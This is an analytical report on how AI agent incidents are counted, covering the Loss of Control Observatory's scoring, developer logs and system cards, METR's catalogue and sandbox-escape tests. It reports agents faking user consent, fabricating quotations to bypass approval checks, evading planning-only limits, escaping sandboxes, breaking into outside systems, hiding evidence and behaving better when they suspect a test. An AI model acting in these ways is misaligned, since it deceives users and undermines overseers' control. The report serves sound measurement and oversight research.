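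A company that discloses its failures can look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic appears often in the recent agent records, largely because it reported what its models had done during its own tests. Ranking developers by their number of records would penalise Anthropic for reporting. Atherton and McGregor warn against using the counts this way. They say a high count for a company may reflect a broad range of products or past tagging habits, and that nobody should present counts as "comparative safety rates" without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of the biases in coverage.

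Elsewhere, McGregor is less cautious, calling the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. The guide more accurately describes it as a selective record of what people have publicly alleged. Such a record is good evidence that a particular kind of failure has happened. Editors added at least 199 records between August and late November 2026, which show that agents have broken into real companies during tests and deleted people's files, but not whether starting an agent is riskier for a user today than it was a year ago.

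## Incidents posted by users

The Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents that users post on X (formerly Twitter), including technical failures that newspapers would ignore. A user whose AI agent deletes the wrong folder, for example, may post a screenshot within minutes, long before any journalist hears about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents they found. But the count depends on which users post on X and on how well a language model analyzes their posts.

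### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The study covers posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. To match the search, a post had to mention AI, contain a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. CLTR used more than 1,000 keywords, ranging from technical terms such as "reward hacking" to "delete", "lie" and "wtf".

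A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then screened the matches. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored each post from 0 to 9. CLTR excluded experiments, kept posts that scored at least 5, and merged those about the same event.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
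| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.49% |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 | 78% |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues call all 183,420 screened posts "incident reports", but only about one in 205 passed their credibility test. The total therefore reflects how much people on X discuss such incidents and is a poor measure of how often they happen.

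### What a score of 5 means

| Score | What the post shows, in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary error is at least as plausible | Excluded |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but with incomplete evidence or other plausible explanations | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an ordinary explanation less plausible, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
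| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the cut-off. CLTR would have reported 182 incidents with a cut-off of 6, and only 30 with a cut-off of 7. A cut-off of 4 would presumably have added many hundreds, since each score has several times as many cases as the one above it.

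The score also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, which readers may want to assess separately. A score of 5 can describe a trivial act with a complete transcript or an alarming one with only a partial screenshot.

According to the scoring model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9, added up over time, should reliably indicate trends. CLTR's headline trend includes all cases scoring 5 or higher, probably because 30 higher-scoring cases in five months are too few to chart. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not break down the monthly figures by score, although doing so would be a useful check. If the 182 stronger cases rose as steeply as the rest, it would be harder to attribute the increase to borderline judgements.

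The one incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to its code, and the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this. The evidence is unusually good because Shambaugh wrote about the incident himself and the blog post was public.

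### Merging posts about one event

Of the 895 credible posts, 112 were about Summer Yue's inbox. CLTR merged such duplicates in three stages:

1. Software compared summaries of the posts by the words they shared and grouped the most similar ones. This turned 895 posts into 809 groups.
2. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups.
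3. A review of every group with three or more posts split some groups and joined others, which raised the total to 698. The paper describes this review as manual, but its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

The review made at least one clear mistake in counting five posts about the coding platform Replit as five separate incidents. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts were about the deletion of a company's production database, two were about a wiped codebase, and one was a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the well-known one from July 2025, three months before the study period. At least some incidents are therefore dated by post rather than by event, so retellings of an old story can add to a recent month's count.

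CLTR may also have counted separate incidents as one. It treated six posts about Claude deleting data as six incidents, partly because they were spread over 67 days, but it treated 11 posts about a deleted home directory as one incident, although they were spread over 90 days. Those 11 posts may all be about one famous deletion, or several users may have lost their home directories in the same way.

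Most incidents did not require merging posts. Nine widely discussed events account for 161 of the credible posts, which leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents. At least 644 incidents, or 92% of the total, therefore have only one credible post.

### How well the model scores posts

To choose a scoring model, CLTR had two expert reviewers score 52 posts and then had nine language models score the same posts three times each. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

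kappa = 1 − (squared differences between two sets of scores ÷ squared differences expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' scores had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6's scores had a kappa of 0.77 with the reviewers' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the model exceeded the agreement between humans, but the comparison slightly favors the model. An average of two people's scores contains less noise than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation, a third reviewer as good as the first two would reach about 0.76 with their average. The model therefore did about as well as another expert would. That is a good result, although picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts tends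 to overstate the winner's performance. The pilot study for MIT's tracker was even smaller, with 10 incidents.

However, kappa is a poor measure of errors at the cut-off. Because it squares the differences, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one point. But the one-point difference between a 4 and a 5 determines whether a post counts as an incident, so a model could have a high kappa and still misclassify many posts.

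Even rare errors matter when a model reads 183,420 posts. If it wrongly accepted 0.2% of them, about 367 of the 895 reports counted as credible, or 41%, would be false. The false share would be 20% at an error rate of 0.1% and 82% at 0.4%.

A test on 52 posts is too small to distinguish between these rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.2% would require it to reject about 1,500 irrelevant posts without a mistake. An easier check would be for experts to read a random sample of the posts that the model accepted. With 200 posts, they could estimate the share of false reports to within about seven percentage points.

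The model also does not always follow its instructions. It should give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, but one of CLTR's examples shows an email exchange instead. In that incident, an agent published malicious software packages to a live public registry. CLTR considers the emails authentic, so including the post probably did not harm the data.

### The 4.9-fold rise

CLTR compared the first 32 days of the study with the last 32 and used two measures of posting volume as baselines.

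| Posts on X | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

Most of the rise came late in the period. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first 32 days, about 3.6 a day in the next 88 and 10.0 a day in the last 32.

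CLTR checked whether the increase could be due to chance using a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in the first month with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs. A difference this large would be extremely unlikely if daily counts had the same distribution in both months (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²).

A regression over the whole period estimates that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When CLTR controlled for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative AI posts, the estimate fell to about 27% a month, which compounds to roughly a 2.6-fold rise over the 120 days between the midpoints of the two months. This growth was still statistically significant in a model that allowed for more variation between days, though much less strongly (p = 0.006). The 2.6-fold figure isn't necessarily correct, because a real increase in incidents would itself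 lead to more posts, and the adjustment removes part of that effect.

These tests show that credible reports grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, but not why. The p-values would be just as small whether agents had become more dangerous, more people had used them, or users had become better at documenting what went wrong.

A fixed rate of classification error could not explain the whole rise. With 1.7 times as many posts, it would produce 1.7 times as many false incidents. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the same error rate would produce only about 112 false incidents in the last month, leaving at least 207 of the 319 to be explained some other way. A fixed error rate can also make the growth rate look lower than it is. At an error rate of 0.2%, about 62 incidents in the first month and 107 in the last would be false, so genuine incidents would have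 risen from 3 to 212.

But the error rate could change if people started posting about different things. An agent's log of a destructive mistake can look like disobedience, so the model may misclassify posts about agents more often than posts about chatbots. In the example below, it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 posts about chatbots and one in 50 posts about agents.

| Invented example | First month | Last month |
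|---|---|---|
| Posts about chatbots | 28,500 | 37,500 |
| Posts about agents | 1,500 | 12,500 |
| False incidents involving chatbots | 29 | 38 |
| False incidents involving agents | 30 | 250 |
| All false incidents | 59 | 288 |

With these made-up error rates, the total number of posts rises 1.7-fold and the number of false incidents rises 4.9-fold, even though none of the incidents are genuine. It is unlikely that every incident in the study was false, but some shift towards agents very probably happened, since OpenClaw and several coding models came out during those months. CLTR could test for it by having people check equal-sized samples of accepted posts from the first and last months.

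Better evidence from users would also raise the number of incidents counted, even if the model made no errors. Coding agents often work in a text window, which is easy to screenshot, and after a famous case users may learn which parts of a log to post. The share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and either better evidence or more misbehaviour could explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, along with wider use of agents.

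### The record in the summer of 2026

The last 32 days of the original study had 319 incidents, more than the 306 in July that made headlines in August as a record. The July count was up from 158 in June.

*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the record was for the 30 days to 7 August, when the observatory found 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. July averaged 9.9 a day, slightly below the last month of the study. The figures are therefore consistent without assuming that CLTR revised its earlier ones.

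| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The near doubling from June to July looks less dramatic in this series because it mostly returned the count to its March level. The new peak is also a record by only a small margin. A rate of 10.5 a day gives 315 incidents in 30 days, 23 fewer than in the new peak, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

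The running total shows that the daily count did not keep climbing after the study. The observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. If this includes the study's 698, it found 966 in the 150 days after the study, or about 6.4 a day. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, which would exclude the cases from 2025. At least 319 of the study's incidents date from 2026, so even then the later average could not have been above 9.0 a day. Both figures are lower than the 10.0 a day in the study's last month.

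Sources also give different start dates for the series. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says monitoring started in November, while IT之家 reports CLTR founded the observatory in February 2026. The study's data go back to October 2025, so CLTR may have collected the early posts before the observatory formally existed.

All of these comparisons assume that CLTR kept the same scoring model, cut-off and search terms. The search terms are hard to keep fixed because they include product names such as OpenClaw and Antigravity, and a fixed list would gradually miss posts that refer to new agents only by name. Updating the list would avoid this but could make later counts not comparable with earlier ones. CLTR could check for this by running the new list on a few weeks of old posts and publishing both counts.

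A steady change in how agents behave can't easily explain a count that halves between March and June and then doubles within a month. Swings in attention are one possible cause, since OpenClaw was a sensation in February and March. A faulty release is another, since GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July. But the cases that CLTR highlighted in August were of a different kind. One agent inserted a fake message from the user to simulate consent, and another imitated the user's writing style to invent an order to delete a source-code directory. A growing share of cases like these would be more worrying than the total itself.

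### Who posts, and what they can prove

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that people on X tend to be technology professionals and enthusiasts, so the count probably includes too many coding agents and too few systems from healthcare, education or government. They would like to add Reddit and GitHub, which would widen the coverage. However, GitHub would bring in even more programmers, and adding either site would raise the count even if the agents had not changed.

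Each new agent product can bring in new users who like to post about it, which can distort the trend in a way that a constant bias towards programmers would not. The paper lists at least nine releases during the study period, including OpenClaw in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Early adopters are probably more likely than later users to test a product's limits and share the results. A burst of incident reports after a launch could therefore fade as the product becomes ordinary, even if it fails just as often.

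Many failures never reach X. Developers may be unable to share a transcript because it contains confidential work, and less technical users may not notice anything unusual. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. They are surely right about the number of incidents, since most people who use agents never post about them, and missed cases could easily outnumber the false ones. But this does not mean that the true number grew 4.9-fold.

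Users can also fake a screenshot or crop out the instruction that caused the behaviour. The scoring model is instructed to reject jokes, scams and promotional posts, and to consider whether the evidence is plausible. This should remove careless fakes, but careful ones are made to look plausible. Links to shared chatbot conversations are more reliable because users cannot edit the text, but many agents work outside chatbots and produce no such link. CLTR could also contact the people who posted the most important cases, as the paper suggests for uses that need more certainty.

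Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their approach to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but a cluster of them can alert regulators to a problem that trials missed. The comparison supports using user reports to discover problems. If ten users independently describe an agent that forges their approval, the developer should investigate, even if two of them are lying. The comparison gives less support to using monthly totals to measure risk, because a news story about a side effect can also prompt more people to report it.

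### What the word "scheming" covers

The terms used for the incidents CLTR counts have become stronger as the figures have spread. The study counted "scheming-related incidents", a broader category than scheming, but Common Dreams, a US news site, reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". The observatory's name refers to loss of control, although many of the users quickly regained control or never lost it.

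Some of the incidents do not involve agents either. Over several months, the chatbot Grok told a user that human teams were reviewing suggested edits to its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, and gave ticket numbers for reviews that did not exist. CLTR lists this as strategic deception, but Grok could equally have been repeatedly inventing plausible answers, an ordinary fault that the scoring instructions are supposed to exclude. Either way, a count of agent incidents would need to leave this case out.

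Two other cases are harder to dismiss because a misread instruction explains them poorly, though each depends on one user's report. Google's Gemini, working in a mode that allowed it only to plan, reportedly created a second agent with permission to edit files and used it to make the changes. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting.

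Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a 2025 critique of laboratory research on scheming, in which Summerfield and others object that some experiments encourage models to misbehave and that researchers often collect anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses. Posts from ordinary use largely avoid the first problem, because nobody designed the situation to produce a result. But they are also anecdotes, and they come with less information about the setting than a laboratory would have. CLTR responds that posts can suggest hypotheses for experiments to test. For example, an experiment could give agents a planning-only mode and record how often they create a helper to get around it.

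The language of intention can also distract from practical causes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines but obscures important issues. The article discusses agents that had escaped from test environments, but its objection also applies to some of CLTR's cases. In one, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed an organisation's live infrastructure, including a database with 2.5 years of student submissions. The cause may simply have been limited capability, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues attach that caveat to their more serious cases. They also say that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme, although many readers will take a 4.9-fold rise in "scheming" to mean that this propensity has increased.

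## What developers and evaluators disclose

The company that runs an AI agent can usually search the full log of every session, including those in which the user noticed nothing, while a user on X can post only what appeared on the screen. OpenAI, for example, ran a monitor for five months over the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported internally and found additional incidents, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

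The number of additional incidents would be very useful to outsiders. If the monitor found 200 genuine incidents and employees had reported 20 of them, employees would have noticed and reported at most 10% of what happened. An analyst could use that share to correct other counts that depend on people's reports, at least for similar users.

Logs also let a company search for past incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic responded by reviewing its own security tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, but it missed some relevant transcripts. In August,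 while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the missed transcripts and a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

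Anthropic therefore took about seven months to find the January break-in, although it had the log all along. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might not have looked until much later, or at all. One company's disclosure can lead others to search their own logs and disclose what they find, so a cluster of incidents in the same month may reflect several companies searching at about the same time.

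The searches also give very different rates. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller search gives a more useful rate, because the model probably couldn't reach the internet in most of the 481 million transcripts. But that rate applies only to security tests, in which evaluators had asked the model to attack something.

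A developer can't see everything its AI systems do or all the harm that results. A log shows that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether the owner had another copy or lost a year's work. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs. If a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it.

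### From the log to the public

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts this figure with the "dozens" OpenAI had mentioned a few days earlier. The word "toll" in the title is too strong, because an episode under examination may turn out to be harmless, and most were not known to have affected anyone outside the companies. But if even one in a hundred was a genuine incident, there were hundreds, far more than the companies had described in public.

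System cards are long documents that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an incident that an outside testing partner found. The model was working in a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files that it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its older logs and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing without anyone noticing.

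Anthropic had also asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal messages. The review found the draft accurate but noted that staff had grouped the compiler incident with two other observations, which the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two and considered both less concerning. Anthropic may well be right, and few companies would have published the criticism, but an outsider using the card would count only one incident from the three observations that staff had grouped together.

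Anthropic says it aims to report incidents that "shed light on the model's behavior". This is a sensible rule for a system card, but like news coverage, it favours new kinds of behaviour over familiar ones. The number of published examples is therefore weak evidence of how common each behaviour is.

### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies heavily on such documents. It held 44 cases in June 2026, from four kinds of source.

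| Source | Cases | How they came to be there |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | METR chose the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | 13 concern Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Opus 4.7 and 1 Opus 4.6 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | An AI agent searched public documents for cases with enough detail, as it did for the system cards |
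| Companies that METR was assessing | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

The total was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so METR had apparently not yet added the Hugging Face attack. METR gathered the cases for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds others as it finds them. The total therefore depends on when its staff have time to look, so a flat total doesn't mean there were few incidents that summer.

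METR sorts each case into one of four tiers for overreach and one of four for deception. The lowest tiers cover behaviour that stays within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers involve getting past routine security or monitoring, and the highest involve resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the cases within each tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

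According to Anthropic's system card, the grader, Mythos 5.1, marks a transcript a little more generously if the prompt names Claude as its author, a bias that no model since Opus 4.7 had shown. This implies that Opus 4.7 had it too. The bias could affect the results because at least 21 of the 44 cases involve Claude models, including seven that involve Opus 4.7. The effect is probably slight, because the grader only decides where a case falls within its tier.

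*Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests that researchers designed to elicit misbehaviour. Without this rule, a research group could add a thousand cases by running one such test a thousand times. The 18 cases from METR's own evaluations still come from conditions unlike everyday use, because the tasks are difficult and an agent can often score better by cheating.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, if someone had applied it. This is reassuring about these 44 cases, but an agent that did erase its traces would be the least likely to end up in the catalogue. By October, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence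 of misbehaviour and that developers should therefore protect their logging tools.

Of the 24 cases from public documents, Anthropic supplied 21 and OpenAI three. These counts depend on how many incidents each company chose to publish, so they don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. If each company had found 100 similar incidents, and Anthropic had published 21 and OpenAI three, the counts would be the same. No public case comes from a document by Google, Meta or xAI, but that doesn't show that their agents never misbehave. Comparisons between Claude models are hardly safer, because Anthropic decided how many examples to include in each system card. Mythos Preview has 13 cases and Opus 4.6 has one.

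### Rates from internal monitoring

A few disclosures include a denominator, which makes them much more informative than a list of cases. The two most useful come from OpenAI's monitor and the monitoring section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company monitored | Its staff's coding agents, over five months | Internal use of Fable 5.1, including evaluations |
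| Unit | Trajectory: the record of one agent's run | Completion: one response by the model |
| Most serious behaviour | No real conversation reached the top severity level, which covers coherent scheming | No overtly malicious acts, long-term deception or deliberate underperformance |
| Lesser behaviour | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of trajectories | Working around restrictions: under 0.01%. Preparing to launch agents with permission checks off: under 0.001% |

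OpenAI's figures come to one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories if there were 10 million trajectories, or one per 50,000 if there were 50 million. The rate of alerts for unprovoked misbehaviour is lower, because many alerts came from staff who were testing the agents by provoking them.

Anthropic's examples illustrate the behaviour behind the percentages. In one, a large deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In another, a user told the model to post a code review, and the model started a second agent with an instruction in the user's name, falsely claiming that the user had written the review comments. The Loss of Control Observatory found similar cases of faked consent in users' posts. Because two such different sources contain the same behaviour, it is probably real, though neither can show how common it is in ordinary use.

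Anthropic also includes some odder cases, at a rate of under 0.001%. In one, the model was asked to count how many alerts in a row had gone unanswered. It made up a user's name, claimed that this user had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter.

Many of these events were only attempts. Auto mode, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they run, blocked three of the attempts the card describes. The AI Incident Database would usually exclude such cases because the system's own safeguard worked. A developer's rate that includes blocked attempts can therefore differ widely from a public count that leaves them out.

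The unit of counting matters just as much, because a long agent session can contain hundreds of completions. If one completion in 10,000 involves a workaround and a session has 200 completions, about 2% of sessions would include a workaround, assuming they are spread evenly. Heavy users could therefore encounter workarounds fairly often even at a rate of 0.01% of completions. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions, and the real share may be much smaller, but nobody can compare that figure with OpenAI's without knowing how many completions the sessions contained.

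Reporting only an upper limit can also hide trends. If the rate rose from 0.002% for one model to 0.008% for the next, both system cards could report "less than 0.01%" and readers would not see the fourfold increase. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 circumvents restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5. It also suspects that Fable 5.1 distorts the user's wishes slightly more often when instructing other agents, but says changes to its own safeguards and instructions may explain the difference. Even with full logs, a developer can have trouble telling whether a change in behavior comes from the model or the surrounding system.

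Both monitors can miss things. OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, goes unmonitored. 0.1% of 20 million trajectories is 20,000, or 20 times the number of moderate alerts, so the gap could matter if agents in those setups misbehave unusually often.

Outside testers have also found faults in what the monitors do cover. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar three-week test of OpenAI's system, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, had also found a number of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's monitor caught everything employees had reported, which is reassuring, but employees can only report incidents they notice, so this is weaker evidence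 that the monitor would catch an agent that hides its actions well.

Both sets of figures describe use inside AI companies, where staff understand agents better than most users do. A small business that gives an agent access to its email and bank accounts could have a much higher rate of accidents, or a lower one if it gives the agent simpler tasks.

### Rates from controlled tests

In a controlled test, the evaluator decides what situation each model faces and how many times, so the denominator is exact. Kovacs (2026) reports one such comparison in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos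 5.2.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller account of its sandbox testing, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). In the test, a model receives a routine task, and something that would help to finish it is placed outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, with a secure outer sandbox to protect real systems. The task may mention urgency, but it includes no instruction to leave the sandbox and no permission to use what is outside.

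Siren measures separately whether a model tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use lacks any reasonable authorisation. The rate of unauthorised use, the strictest measure, fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. But the newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The 39% and 3.1% probably correspond to the middle measure, use of any kind. A company could truthfully report either that unauthorised use has almost disappeared or that its latest models reach outside, or try to, in up to a third of scenarios.

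The results also depend on the model's setup. When the developer's standing instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. Adding auto mode and a tool for reporting security holes cut unauthorised use to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Mythos 5 scored 25.8% in one setup and 0.1% in another, a bigger difference than the one between Mythos 5 and its successors.

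When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password, every model tried to find or guess credentials in 100% of trials. Training had inadvertently rewarded this, and Anthropic has since removed the affected training tasks. How serious the 100% rate is depends on how often users leave agents at login screens.

Siren tests models in deliberately tempting situations, so its rates greatly exceed those in ordinary use. Mythos 5.1 made unauthorised use of outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, while Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, working around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. The two figures measure different behaviours in different units, but most of the gap probably exists because models in ordinary use rarely encounter situations like an insecure sandbox with a useful password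 just outside it.

### Falling test rates and rising counts

A falling test rate and a rising public count can both be correct, most simply because use can grow faster than the rate falls. Mythos 5.2's test rate is about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's, but if agents encountered insecure sandboxes 20 times as often, the number of incidents would still rise by about 60%.

The count can rise even if use doesn't grow, because older models remain in service after better ones come out and because companies discover old incidents. In August, for example, Anthropic found the break-in from January. Siren also measures only one type of behaviour. A model that never leaves its sandbox can still delete the wrong folder inside it, and such deletions make up many of the incidents that users report.

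In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this task could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. A database might record all nine runs as a single incident.

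### When a model suspects a test

Low test rates are less reassuring if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit and found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness could make the results too favourable, but a model might also misbehave more if it believes nothing in the test is real.

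A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the sandbox results. Assume that a model never uses outside resources when it suspects a test:

test rate = share of scenarios without suspicion × rate when the model suspects nothing

If Mythos 5 never suspected a test and Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying rate of 39%, Mythos 5.2 would score 3.1% only if it suspected a test, and behaved well because of it, in 92% of scenarios. The audit's 43% is much lower, but it comes from a different set of situations. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of AISI's own tests. A model can consider that possibility without acting on it, so suspicion probably explains only part of the improvement, but the published figures can't rule out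 that it explains a large part.

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in follow-up tests of the AISI incident. But they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring real work largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a good reason to publish monitoring rates alongside test rates.

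### What companies publish after an incident

The best-documented incidents of 2026 reached the public in quite different ways.

| Incident | First public account | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | OpenAI, eight days after the activity ended | The models exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment |
| Claude models enter outside systems in four tests | Anthropic, on 30 July for three and 9 September for the one from January | A misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet |
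| Mythos 5 affects real people during AISI's test | AISI, on 4 August | The model exceeded the test's scope, with internet access on |
| Test agents probe Epoch AI's website and impersonate its staff | Epoch AI, the organisation affected | An outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs |

OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, but its first account was incomplete. According to articles in the AI Incident Database, the company said a week later that the attack had also reached other companies' accounts and services. Anthropic's accounts came later but contained more analysis, including how many transcripts it had searched and what it had missed. An early account lets affected companies protect themselves, but a later one is usually better for counting incidents.

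METR's outside inquiry shows how much detail can remain hidden. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. The AI Incident Database counts all of this as one incident. The inquiry did not cover earlier episodes during training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

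Companies' explanations of the cause deserve some caution. In the four Claude cases, Anthropic reports that the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, so a misconfiguration was clearly part of the cause. Misconfiguration is a weaker explanation for AISI's test, where some prompts were misconfigured but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, according to Scientific American. For the compiler incident, Anthropic blames a lack of "proper instructions about the boundaries of a task" and rates the severity as low. The partner also considered it a borderline case, which makes the rating more credible than Anthropic's judgment of its own model would be alone.

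Google's best-known agent incidents, the Antigravity deletions, became public through the users who lost their files. Outsiders therefore know what those users saw, but they don't have the logs to work out why the agent chose the wrong path, or the total number of uses to calculate how often such deletions happen.

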